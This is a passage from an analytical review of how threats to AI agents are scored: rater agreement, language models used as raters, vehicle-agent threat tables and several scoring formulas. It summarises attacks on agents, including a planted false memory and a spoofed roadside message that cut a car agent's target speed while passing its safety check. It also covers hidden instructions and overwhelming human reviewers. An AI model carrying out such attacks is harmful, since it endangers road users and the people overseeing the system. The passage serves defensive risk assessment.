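Putting the numbers next to the word seems to work better. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested several formats on 924 people, including one that put the range in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of the same data, also describes an experiment in which 1,202 people agreed better when they saw a numeric range, with or without a word, than when they saw only a word. For a threat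 table, this favours putting an entry such as "Possible (1–10% in the next 12 months)" in the cell itself, so that raters have to think about probability as well as difficulty.

### Whether people agree

In the most relevant test, by Aviv and colleagues, eight people from universities and industry independently rated a sample of 25 from the 48 payment threats that one rater had already scored with OWASP's AIVSS. After two practice examples, each person rated 15 threats, five that everyone rated and ten that only their half of the group rated. For each threat, they filled in 11 CVSS metrics and the ten amplification factors, which are agent properties, such as memory or tool use, that AIVSS rates 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers calculated the scores and bands afterwards, which made it harder for raters to steer towards a preferred answer.

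Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92.3% of the time, and the group matched the original rater's band in 111 of 120 ratings. After correcting for chance agreement, Gwet's AC2 was 0.984 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.802 (95% interval 0.520 to 0.978). On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The coefficients differ because they estimate chance agreement differently. Alpha is lower when most items fall into one category, since raters who always answered "Medium" would agree without reading anything. That applies here because only eight of the 48 threats reached High in any setting, so at least 17 of the 25 in the sample were Medium or lower. Alpha, with its wide interval, is the more cautious measure.

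Raters can also agree on a band more easily than on the factor ratings behind it. AIVSS averages the CVSS score with the sum of the ten factors, so moving one factor from 0 to 1 changes the result by about half a point. The Medium band runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so two raters could give opposite answers on six of the ten factors and still both arrive at Medium. The study doesn't report how often its raters agreed on individual factors.

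The raters also did not have to estimate how probable an attack was. The researchers gave every threat the same value for how far real attackers have developed it, and assumed no defences. The result is good evidence that people can use the AIVSS categories consistently enough to reach the same band, but much weaker evidence that they would agree when a table requires them to estimate likelihood.

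In two other studies, raters judged likelihood directly, and they agreed poorly. In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters per harm. They used a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" for statements such as "this harm is likely to happen". The average chance-corrected agreement between pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate AI responses about mental health, and alpha was almost exactly zero for both likelihood and severity. The experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, and they disagreed systematically because they worked from different clinical frameworks. Neither study concerns attacks on agents, and *Farsight* gave its raters no definitions of the levels, so raters using a well-designed threat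 table might agree more.

CVSS has a longer record. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use it at work. Each participant rated four flaws with version 3.1. One metric, Scope, asks whether a flaw lets the attacker affect anything beyond the vulnerable component. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on it for all five flaws examined, and the agreement coefficients were below 0.1. (Version 4.0 has dropped Scope.)

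Raters also disagree about what counts as user interaction. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code on a web page, and the code runs when someone visits. The official examples count the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did. Almost the same question comes up in rating the email assistant, when an employee asks for a summary of a thread that contains hidden instructions.

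Raters were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 participants again rated two of the flaws they had rated before, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed, 24 downwards and 27 upwards. This nearly even split suggests unsteady judgement more than a group that had become stricter. A one-band change between last year's threat table and this year's may therefore not reflect any change in the agent.

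These results probably overstate how much raters disagree in everyday work. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose metrics that experts had called contentious. Participants also answered alone, although they reported that about ten people are usually involved in an assessment at work. But the survey didn't examine agreement on the metrics that depend most on context, such as impact, which drew more complaints about missing information. The paper also cites an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi in which 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the official database.

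Experience does not reliably improve ratings. Wunder and colleagues found no effect from years of using CVSS. People who consulted the official documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read it. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) had 73 students and professionals assess 30 flaws. They felt confident in only 39% of the 1,924 valid assessments. Professionals were confident 48% of the time, slightly less often than security students. Severity tables could include raters' confidence with little extra work, so that readers would know which scores were close to guesses.

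### Language models as raters

Language models are an obvious way to fill a table with 75 or more cells, because they can rate every threat several times in minutes and fatigue doesn't affect their ratings.

Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, compared five models from 2025 with 50 security and IT professionals. Both groups read 18 descriptions of a business partner's security practices and rated the risk from 0 to 10. The models' ratings broadly followed the same pattern as the professionals' (correlation 0.81) but were lower on average, at 1.94 against 3.60. A company that investigated every case with an average rating above 3 would investigate 15 of the 18 if it used the professionals' ratings, but only three if it used the models'.

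The paper concludes that the models underestimated risk. That may be true, but the study has no record of what went wrong at such partners, and most of the descriptions were favourable. The professionals also disagreed widely among themselves, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points. The comparison does show that a company couldn't replace its staff with these models and keep its old threshold.

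*FUSE* (2026), which evaluates dangerous capabilities of language models, also found that a model put responses in much the same order as three chemical and biological safety experts did, but scored them 18 to 24 points higher. In the part of the test that scored defence, the higher scores made behaviour look safer than the experts thought it was, and the gap was widest for the most unsafe cases. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests how well models explain web attacks, found the reverse problem. A model judge gave 94.3% of its scores within one point of the expert average, but the rank correlation was only 0.32. With averages of about 4.8 for the experts and 4.7 for the judge, nearly all the scores can be close even if the order is badly off. A team therefore needs to check that a model matches experts' order before using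 it to rank threats, or their score levels before using it to block releases.

A rating can depend more on the choice of model than on the threat, so getting the same answer from one model five times shows only that the model is stable. Hossain and colleagues gave the same 100 add-ons to four older open models, which flagged between 35% and 95% of them as vulnerable. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) had models answer security surveys as if they were experts. Different models agreed little with one another or with six human experts, who also disagreed among themselves.

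Models should choose the individual ratings and leave the arithmetic to ordinary software, which makes the score consistent with the ratings but doesn't correct wrong ones. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a small model without special training wrote both the individual CVSS ratings and a final score. That score matched the one calculated from the ratings in only 3.4% of cases. Calculating the severity label from the ratings raised its accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%, but calculating the numeric score this way increased its average error from 1.58 to 2.08 points.

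### Improving agreement, and its limits

A good first step is to define each level by something a rater can observe. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, three security annotators first rated independently, and their chance-corrected agreement on one set of scores was only 0.22 to 0.41. The paper attributes the low agreement to annotators using the scale differently and applying different criteria. After two rounds of calibration against shared reference points, the annotators settled the final scores by consensus, and a fourth expert checked them.

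An anchor also needs a rule for what counts as evidence. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level in 96.7%. (Two people choosing at random on a four-level scale would be within one level 62.5% of the time.) They disagreed mostly where documents described a control but the assessors could find no file or setting that enforced it. The framework gives unclear cases the lower rating. A threat table could likewise give no credit for human approval until someone has seen it stop a test message.

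Worked examples help when they cover cases that are hard to rate; raters learn little from obvious attacks. For instance, an example showing whether asking an agent for a summary counts as user interaction would resolve the same disagreement in several rows of the table. The examples should appear next to the field where the rater chooses a level. CVSS spreads its guidance over three documents, and Wunder and colleagues suspect that this is one reason so few people consult it.

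Raters should also work independently before they discuss their ratings. This won't make their first answers agree, but it shows where they differ and stops the most senior person from setting everyone's rating. The discussion can then focus on the cells with the widest gaps. Some gaps will close quickly because a rater missed a fact, while others will come from different views of what matters, as with the mental health experts. An average would hide those differences, so the table can print both ratings with the reason for each.

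Hiding the final score until the ratings are complete helps stop raters from choosing ratings to get the score they want. One participant in the survey by Wunder and colleagues admitted arbitrarily choosing "Physical" as the attack vector to force a low score. The participant may have been right that the flaw was minor, but the rating would have misled anyone who later used the attack vector to choose a defence.

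None of this makes the agreed answer correct. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, had six language models rate more than 31,000 software flaws from their written descriptions. The best model, GPT-5, matched the recorded CVSS ratings 79% of the time. On the metric for loss of availability, all six models missed the recorded value for the same 28.7% of flaws. Combining the models' answers raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The paper blames much of this on descriptions that leave out facts such as which privileges an attacker needs. (The recorded values come from human raters, so some of the models' "errors" may be correct.)

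Raters who read the same incomplete description can all make the same mistake. Suppose eight careful raters read that a person approves every action the email assistant takes, but the description omits that the assistant saves notes to memory without asking. They could all give memory poisoning a low likelihood, and their agreement would make the mistake harder to spot.

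## Adding ratings: fifteen threats in six vehicle settings

The simplest way to combine ratings is to add them, as in the email table. Eslami and Yu do the same for cars that carry AI agents. They score OWASP's threats T1 to T15 in six settings, which gives 90 scores. The settings pair each type of driver, a person or the car itself, with an agent of low, medium or high agency.

The car has two agents. The Personal Agent talks to the people in the car, stores their preferences and works out what they want. The Driving Strategy Agent uses this to propose, for example, a target speed. Conventional software with fixed rules then checks the proposal against physical and legal limits before it can affect the driving.

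Each threat gets four ratings in each setting:

- safety impact: the effect on the vehicle's safety and control
- stealth: how hard the attack is to notice
- persistence: whether the attack survives from one session to the next or spreads through memory
- semantic misalignment: how far the attack distorts the agent's goals or its reading of what the user wants

The levels are Low, Medium, High and Critical (L, M, H and C). Eslami and Yu convert them to 1, 2, 3 and 4, then add the four ratings. The choice of numbers is arbitrary because the levels have only an order. Totals of 4–7 are Low, 8–10 Medium, 11–13 High and 14–16 Critical.

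Here are two of the threats, with the ratings in the order above:

| Setting | Memory poisoning (T1) | Overwhelming the human reviewer (T10) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, low agency | L L L L = 4, Low | L L L L = 4, Low |
| Manual, medium agency | M M H M = 9, Medium | M M M M = 8, Medium |
| Manual, high agency | H H H H = 12, High | M M M M = 8, Medium |
| Autonomous, low agency | M L L M = 6, Low | L L L L = 4, Low |
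| Autonomous, medium agency | H H H H = 12, High | M M L M = 7, Low |
| Autonomous, high agency | C H C C = 15, Critical | M M L M = 7, Low |

Low persistence is an odd rating for an attack on memory. The rating makes sense if a low-agency agent keeps almost nothing between trips, but then the attack can hardly happen, and "not applicable" would be a better entry than 4.

Two of the published totals don't match their ratings. The ratings for memory poisoning in the autonomous, low-agency setting add up to 6, but the paper gives 7, which is in the same band. The ratings for unexpected code execution (T11) in the manual, high-agency setting are C H C H, which add up to 14, but the paper gives 13. T11 has the same four ratings in the autonomous, medium-agency setting, where the paper gives the total as 14, so identical ratings are High in one table and Critical in another. Either the total of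 13 or one of the letters beside it is probably a misprint.

If the letters are right, the 90 scores fall into these bands:

| Setting | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, low agency | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manual, medium agency | 0 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Manual, high agency | 0 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Autonomous, low agency | 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous, medium agency | 1 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
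| Autonomous, high agency | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

### What addition does to a dangerous threat

Four ratings with four levels each allow 256 combinations, of which 35 fall in the Low band, 115 in Medium, 91 in High and 15 in Critical. A threat needs to be bad in nearly every respect to reach the Critical band, because even three Critical ratings and one Low add up to only 13.

Addition also lets one rating cancel another. If an attack becomes one level more dangerous to people but one level easier to notice, its total stays the same. Of the 64 combinations with Critical safety impact, only 10 reach the Critical band, while 34 are High, 19 are Medium and one is Low. Conversely, 10 of the 64 combinations with Low safety impact fall in the High band.

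The single Low case is plausible. *MemPoison* (2026), which develops an attack on agents' memory, cites earlier work suggesting that an attacker could make a driving agent stop abruptly in normal conditions. Suppose this happens once, on a motorway. It could kill people, so safety impact is Critical. But everyone notices it, it is over in seconds, and it may leave the agent's goals unchanged. The total is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, or Low.

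*Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026), a threat-modelling framework from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, gives a contrasting example. An attacker plants a rule in the car's memory to send its location to an outsider whenever the temperature passes 25°C. This has little effect on driving, but it lasts and is very hard to notice. Ratings of L C C L would give a score of 10, or Medium. A table meant for a safety-critical vehicle would then rank a privacy leak above a possible pile-up.

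None of the published scores shows this problem, because the four ratings in each of the 90 cells differ by at most one level. That is slightly suspicious, since only 46 of the 256 possible combinations are that close. Because the ratings are so close, the final band matches the safety rating in 81 cells. The other three ratings raise it in four cells and lower it in five. For instance, unexpected code execution and rogue agents (T13) both have High safety impact in the autonomous, low-agency setting but are scored Medium overall.

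The raters may have started from an overall impression of each threat, or the rows may be too broad to rate in any other way. It seems less likely that these threats really are about equally bad in all four respects. Stappen and colleagues criticise the OWASP list for being too broad, because most of its categories name a method of attack and leave the harm open. Memory poisoning, for example, could leak a driver's location, frighten the driver with alarming messages or bias the agent's recommendations. Each of these harms would get different ratings, and a rater who has to cover all of them with four letters will probably choose something in the middle.

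OWASP's overlapping categories also inflate the number of Critical labels. Eslami and Yu describe a chain in which an attacker plants false preferences in memory (T1), the Personal Agent gradually misreads what the user wants (T6), and the Driving Strategy Agent then plans for the wrong goal (T7). In the autonomous, high-agency setting, these three threats score 15, 15 and 16, so one attack accounts for three of the ten Critical labels.

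Eslami and Yu conclude that threats to the agent's reasoning dominate the upper end of the tables, and that traditional cybersecurity alone can't contain them. The second claim may well be true, but the scoring method favours the first, because one of the four ratings measures distorted goals and meaning, which is close to the definition of several of these threats. Without that rating, memory poisoning ties with privilege compromise, a familiar permissions problem, at 11 in the autonomous, high-agency setting, instead of scoring higher. Even with the rating included, unexpected code execution, another conventional security problem, comes first or joint first in four of the six settings.

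### Severity without likelihood

Because the four ratings leave out likelihood, two threats can have the same score but differ widely in risk. For example, unexpected code execution and misaligned behaviour both score the maximum of 16 in the autonomous, high-agency setting, regardless of how often each one happens. The stealth rating captures some of the likelihood, since an attack that nobody notices is more likely to finish, but it doesn't measure how often attacks are attempted.

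Memory poisoning shows how much this leaves out. The attacker first has to get the false entry stored. Many agents save only selected parts of what they read, and according to *MemPoison*, earlier attacks fail against this kind of memory, so its own attack is designed to get through the selection. The agent then has to retrieve the entry, which Stappen and colleagues treat as a separate trigger. If the agent checks a source automatically, the attacker can wait. Otherwise, the attacker also has to get the agent to check it. Two versions of the attack could therefore have the same four ratings but very different chances of working.

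Those chances are hard to quantify. Stappen and colleagues' attack-path tool adds up the steps an attacker needs, but it treats every link as equally easy to exploit. A rough rating is still possible. *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) reviews more than 170 papers and proposes qualitative measures of exposure as well as severity. An exposure column in the vehicle tables would at least separate attacks that any passerby could attempt from those that need access to the car's internal network.

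### Does autonomy amplify every threat?

In Eslami and Yu's tables, autonomous operation raises most threat scores but not all of them, although they write that it "amplifies every threat category, regardless of agency level." Each threat has a manual and an autonomous score at each level of agency, which gives 45 comparisons. The autonomous score is higher in 37, equal in 6 and lower in 2. Correcting the two totals doesn't change these counts.

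Both falls are for the same threat, overwhelming the human reviewer (T10). Human manipulation (T15) accounts for three of the six ties because its ratings are identical in manual and autonomous cars at every level of agency. The other three ties are T10 at low agency, and resource overload (T4) and human attacks on multi-agent systems (T14) at high agency.

The safety rating for resource overload is High both for an assistant to a driver and for a driverless car, which is hard to explain. In this attack, someone floods the agents with work so that they respond late or plan from incomplete information. One would expect a higher rating for the driverless car, because it has to do something in the meantime, while a driver can ignore a slow assistant. The raters may have assumed that the fixed-rule software would take over, but the paper gives no reason.

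Some of the increases are also questionable. Persistence rises in 20 of the 45 comparisons, but it isn't obvious why a planted memory should last longer when the car drives itself. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned information through an agent's memory over many sessions, found that a single poisoned observation can affect later sessions, with large differences between memory systems. This suggests that the persistence rating should depend mainly on which memory system the car uses. Driving mode could plausibly matter because a driver might notice that the car keeps suggesting strange speeds and clear its memory, while a passenger who isn't paying attention would not. But in that case the rating reflects how soon someone notices, which the stealth rating already partly covers.

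Because the tables vary agency separately from autonomy, they can also show which matters more to the scores. Starting with a manually driven car and a low-agency agent, the company could either remove the driver or keep the driver and raise the agent to medium agency. Raising agency gives a higher score than removing the driver for nine of the fifteen threats and the same score for the other six.

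This result is interesting if the levels are clearly defined, but the severity analysis doesn't specify which tools, permissions or memory the agent has at each one. The step from low to medium agency might therefore be small or large, and a manufacturer using the tables would have to guess which one describes its car.

### Threats that need a human

OWASP's threat guide helps explain the exceptions. It has a series of questions for readers about their system, including whether the AI needs human engagement to reach its goals or work effectively. Two threats are listed under that question: overwhelming the human in the loop and human manipulation. They are also the only two threats in the vehicle tables whose scores never rise when the car becomes autonomous.

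Swamping a reviewer works only while someone has to answer the agent's questions, as in the email table, but manipulation only needs someone who trusts the agent. In one of OWASP's examples, a business assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user pays the attacker. A passenger in a driverless car could fall for that as easily as a driver could, and arguably has more time to make the payment.

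The scores for T10 don't reflect this reasoning well. At medium and high agency, the total falls from 8 to 7 only because persistence drops from Medium to Low. Safety impact stays at Medium, even though there is no longer a driver to confuse. The one-level drop in persistence is enough to move the threat from Medium to Low, since 8 is the bottom of the Medium band. At low agency, the total can't fall because the manual score is already the minimum of 4.

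The T10 scores for manual driving look too low. Eslami and Yu consider the harm that can follow when a tired or flustered driver gives hasty answers and the agent bases its plans on them. They don't consider the more direct danger that the questions distract the driver. Stappen and colleagues list an agent that bombards a driver with questions on a highway as a threat to life and bodily health, their most serious category. They cite research showing that attention can take up to 27 seconds to recover after a voice interaction. A car at 100 km/h covers 750 metres in that time. With distraction included, a safety rating of High for manual driving would be easy to defend.

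Driverless cars raise a different problem because a human is often still involved. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one worker for every 43 cars. An attacker who wanted to overwhelm the human reviewers would only need to make enough cars ask for help at once, rather than distract thousands of separate drivers.

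Something similar has already happened without an attacker. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, three or more of the cars got in the way of emergency crews. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and fire crews heading to two fires found their route blocked.

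The vehicle tables give T10 its lowest ratings in the autonomous settings partly because they score one car at a time. A person who reviews requests from dozens of cars can become a bottleneck for all of them, and the harm can fall on people outside the cars. T10 may even deserve a higher rating in the autonomous settings than in the others. Senator Markey's office (2026), in a report on remote assistance at seven companies, argues that such assistance needs far stricter safeguards in cars without a safety driver than in cars with one.

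Remote workers could also do harm by giving bad advice. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from a remote operator, but his office says a federal investigation into a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. If a car sometimes follows bad advice, a backlog that rushes operators is a safety problem as well as a traffic problem.

The practical fix is to give the threat table separate columns for cars with no human help and cars with shared remote help. T10 would then fall to "not applicable" in the first column, but in the second it could well score higher than it does with a driver, particularly if the column also showed how many cars each worker handles.

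### What the experiments support

Eslami and Yu also ran two small experiments with the language model Llama 3.1. In the first, they added one false entry to the Personal Agent's memory, saying that the car should not exceed about 45 km/h because of minor internal issues. Target speeds in eight driving scenarios, some routine and some urgent, then fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. The safety check accepted the new speeds because they were within its limits.

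In the second experiment, the false information came from outside the car, for example as a message from roadside equipment that maintenance work had cut the speed limit from 80 to 40 km/h. The target speed fell in all four scenarios. In one high-speed scenario it dropped from about 90 to 36 km/h, and in a residential one it dropped from 45 to 9 km/h after the attacker presented the slowdown as a community initiative.

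These results support some of the ratings for memory poisoning. A single plausible sentence changed the agent's plans in every scenario, which fits a high rating for semantic misalignment. It also got past the automatic check, which is some evidence of stealth, though a passenger would surely notice a car doing 40 km/h on an urgent trip. Persistence is less clear because, although the entry affected several scenarios, the experiment doesn't appear to have tested whether it would survive weeks of new memories.

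The evidence for Critical safety impact is weakest. Eslami and Yu describe the lower speeds as physically safe, and on a quiet street they are mostly a nuisance. On a fast road, driving at 36 km/h could cause a rear-end collision, so the safety check's limits may test safety too narrowly. An abrupt stop, which *MemPoison* mentions, would justify a higher rating than slow driving does, but neither experiment produced one.

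The same tension recurs throughout the rest of the paper. According to the paper, the final plan remains operationally safe under manipulated goals (T6), and the proposals that result from identity spoofing (T9) still follow normal safety rules. Yet both threats have Critical safety impact in the autonomous, high-agency setting. Either the raters assumed that the safety check could fail, or they counted dangers that it doesn't look for. Readers need to know which, because a manufacturer with a better safety check could reasonably lower the ratings in the second case but might not be able to in the first.

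The experiments also don't test the main pattern in the tables. Eslami and Yu placed the false memory themselves, so the result doesn't show how often an outsider could do it. They didn't compare agents with different levels of agency, or the same attack with and without a driver. The rise from 4 to 15 for memory poisoning is therefore based on judgement.

The severity analysis doesn't report who chose the 360 ratings, whether more than one person rated each threat, or how closely the raters agreed. It also doesn't define the four severity levels, beyond ranking them from least to most severe. So another team could follow every published instruction, rate the same car and get different totals.

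The paper's stated limitations concern the car's design and don't cover the scoring. They are that real systems may not separate the two agents as fully as the paper's design does, that the agents could respond to each other in unexpected ways, and that different AI models and training methods could change the attack surface. Any of these could alter a rating. For example, if the two agents shared a memory, a false entry might reach the Driving Strategy Agent directly, and the low-agency scores for memory poisoning would be too low.

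Eslami and Yu plan further work in simulation and with prototypes, which could test the scores more directly. A useful trial would be to plant the same false memory at each level of agency, with and without a driver, and record how often the car endangered the traffic around it. Even a rough count would show whether the largest jump in the memory-poisoning row, from 6 to 12 when an autonomous car's agent goes from low to medium agency, matches a real increase in danger.

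## Multiplying, averaging and looking up ratings

Adding ratings lets a mild rating offset a dangerous one, which is how a sudden stop on a motorway could be rated Low in the vehicle tables. Other schemes multiply the ratings, average them, or look up the combined score in a table.

### Multiplying three ratings

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, score ten threats to an agent that monitors a computer network. They rate each threat Low (1), Medium (2) or High (3) for likelihood ($P$), impact ($I$) and exploitability ($E$), then multiply:

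$$R = P \times I \times E$$

Tampering with the agent's memory, for example, scores 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Multiplication makes it harder for one bad rating to give a threat a high score. One High and two Lows score 3 out of a possible 27, whereas addition would give 5 out of 9.

The drawback is that the scores are few and unevenly spaced. The 27 possible combinations give only ten scores: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 18 and 27. Sixteen of the combinations score 6 or less, and no score falls between 18 and 27. The ten threats share four scores:

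| Score | Threats |
|---|---|
| 27 | Resource exhaustion |
| 18 | Manipulating the model's reasoning steps; exploiting its planning; attacks through other agents |
| 12 | Manipulated input; memory tampering; misuse of critical systems; supply-chain compromise |
| 9 | Goal manipulation; poisoning the knowledge base |

A team with the budget to fix two of the four threats that score 12 could not use the score to choose which two. The tie also hides that manipulated input has High likelihood and Medium impact, while the other three have the reverse.

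A score of 9 is also hard to interpret. The paper's example describes ratings of 3, 3 and 1, which multiply to 9, as a high-priority area, but 9 is the lowest score in the table, and both threats with that score have those same ratings.

Likelihood and exploitability also overlap. The paper defines likelihood as the probability that a threat occurs, and exploitability as how easily an adversary can carry it out, given the system's exposure, the access required and the complexity of the attack. Easier attacks are more likely, so ease raises both ratings. If a new defence moves both from High to Low, the score falls to a ninth of its old value, not to a third as it would if only one rating changed.

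The formula would make more sense if $P$ were the chance that someone tries the attack and $E$ the chance that an attempt works, the two estimates NIST combines. This would also explain how the two threats at the bottom can have High likelihood but Low exploitability, since attackers could try often and rarely succeed.

Zambare and colleagues tested the top-scoring threat by replaying recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets a second. The agent's dashboard normally updates every seven or eight seconds. They report in one passage that this interval grew about 13-fold, and in another that it grew to 13 seconds. A 13-fold increase would mean an update about every minute and a half, and an agent that slow might miss the start of an attack. At 13 seconds the agent would still be usable, so whether the High impact rating is justified depends on which figure is right.

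### Multiplying impact by autonomy

*Recursive Governance* puts autonomy into the formula itself. It scores whole agents at a financial institution instead of individual threats, using impact ($I$, from 1 to 10), autonomy ($A$, from 1 to 5) and a tool score ($T$, up to 20):

$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,T, \qquad T = \min\Bigl(\sum_s w_s n_s,\; 20\Bigr)$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of tools in severity class $s$, and $w_s$ is that class's weight. The weight is 0.5 for tools that only read internal data, 1 for tools that read external data, 2.5 for tools that make reversible changes, and 5 for tools that make irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer. The email table's three columns are levels 1, 3 and 5 of the autonomy scale.

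The maximum score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or above are in Tier 1, the strictest tier. Those that score from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. An agent that executes trades has $I = 10$, $A = 5$ and $T = 13$, so it scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2 and is in Tier 1.

Multiplying by autonomy has an advantage over adding it, because removing the reviewer should matter less when the agent is harmless. With multiplication, one more level of autonomy adds 6 points for an agent with an impact of 10 but only 0.6 for an agent with an impact of 1.

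The cap on $T$ also helps keep a large number of read-only tools from dominating the score. One of the paper's example agents indexes documents using 60 read-only tools. If the formula added the tool weights to $I \times A$, this agent would score 32, almost all of it from tools that can't change anything. With the cap and the weighting, it scores 9.2. But the cap discards information, because four wire-transfer tools and forty read-only ones both reach the limit of 20.

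The formula's main fault is that it counts autonomy twice. An impact rating ($I$) of 10 means write access to a trading or credit-decision system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation". The lack of confirmation therefore raises $I$, which the formula then multiplies by an autonomy rating that is high for the same reason. Write access also counts twice, in $I$ and in $T$.

If the company starts requiring approval for every trade, $A$ falls from 5 to 1. $I$ also has to fall, because the agent no longer meets the definition of a 10 rating. If the assessor lowers $I$ to 5, the level for recommendations that a human decision-maker acts on, the score drops from 35.2 to 8.2. Lowering $A$ alone would have reduced it to 11.2.

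Both results are in Tier 3, as are the scores of all other agents with an approver, because a score can't exceed 14 when $A$ is 1. Tier 1 agents have to pass tests with adversarial prompt injections, while Tier 3 agents need only checks on the distribution of their outputs. An agent that can wire money after a tired employee clicks "approve" would therefore skip the prompt injection tests, which are the ones it most needs.

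A daily log review has a similar effect. It sets $A$ to 3, which limits the score to 26, so no agent can reach Tier 1. With this review, the trading agent falls to 23.2, in Tier 2, even though its trades have already gone through by the time anyone reads the log.

### Averaging with an override

The ARC framework from Liu and colleagues rates twelve properties of an agent from 1 to 3. They include its autonomy, the reach of its decisions, whether its actions are reversible, how long it keeps memories, and how sensitive its data is. ARC then averages the ratings:

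$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} r_i$$

If a property doesn't apply, ARC leaves it out and divides by the number that remain. The tier depends on this average, on the highest single rating and on the agent's level on the Feng scale. ARC numbers its tiers in the opposite direction from *Recursive Governance*, so Tier 3 is the strictest:

- Tier 3: any rating is 3, or the agent is at Level 5.
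- Tier 2: the highest rating is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Levels 3 and 4 also lift borderline agents into this tier.
- Tier 1: every rating is 1, and the average is below 1.5.

One of the paper's examples is a decision-support system whose ratings add up to 17, for an average of 1.42. The average alone would put it in the lowest tier, but it gets a 3 for data sensitivity because it may handle medical or financial records, and the override moves it to Tier 3. This fixes the main weakness of sums and averages, which is that low ratings can offset a high one. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should do that.

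However, the override makes the average redundant, because the highest rating alone determines the tier. Liu and colleagues still use the average to separate Low from Medium, but an average of 1.5 requires at least one rating of 2 or more, which already puts the agent above Tier 1.

A rule that sets an agent's tier by the highest of its twelve ratings puts most agents in the top tier. Of the 531,441 possible combinations of ratings, one gives Tier 1, 4,095 give Tier 2, and the other 99% give Tier 3. Real agents aren't spread evenly across the combinations, but the paper's seven example agents show the same tendency, with four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. The decision-support system, which only advises people, is in the same tier as driverless cars and surgical robots.

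The rule has a worse problem in a threat-by-autonomy table. The email assistant would get a 3 for its long-term memory, which would put it in Tier 3 whether a person approved every action or nobody reviewed anything. The tier would therefore not help the company decide how much approval to require.

A single mistaken rating can also change the tier. ARC's example transaction agent has a 1 for action authority, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory", although Liu and colleagues describe such agents as able to execute financial or commercial actions. In the rubric, full authority to execute transactions is a 3. Changing the rating from 1 to 3 raises the average only from 1.25 to 1.42 but moves the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

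Raters can also score properties too high. If they wrongly give a 3 to one property in twenty, and the errors are independent, an agent that deserves no 3s still has a 46% chance of ending up in Tier 3.

### When one property counts twice

ARC also counts autonomy twice, once among the twelve ratings and again as a level on the Feng scale. This does little harm, because an agent at Level 5 should already have a 3 for autonomy, and repeating the highest rating doesn't raise it. Double counting matters more in a sum or an average, where it doubles the property's weight, and in a product, where it squares the property's effect.

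An assessor can find double counting by changing one fact about the agent and checking why each rating changes. Removing the approver from the email assistant can raise both likelihood and impact, but for separate reasons, so both increases belong in the score. In *Recursive Governance*, removing the approver raises impact only because the definition mentions approval, even though the same bad trade would lose the same amount of money with or without an approver.

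Defining impact as the harm done if the action goes through, regardless of who approved it, would fix the overlap. Agents with an approver would still always stay in Tier 3.

### Looking up software control and severity

A lookup table lists the result for every combination of ratings, so its makers can set each cell separately. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, uses one for software. The standard combines severity with probability for hazards in general. For software, it replaces probability with the degree of control the software has, because it treats the probability of a software failure as very difficult to determine and impossible to base on historical data. People assessing new AI agents have much the same difficulty estimating the probability of failure.

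The five control categories are in effect an autonomy scale:

1. Autonomous: the software controls hardware, and nothing can reliably detect a problem and step in before an accident.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in. This category also covers displays that require an operator to act immediately.
3. Redundant fault tolerant: something or someone else has to complete the software's command, and there are several independent safeguards against each hazard. Software that supplies information for critical decisions can also belong here if it has such safeguards.
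4. Influential: the software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting.
5. No safety impact.

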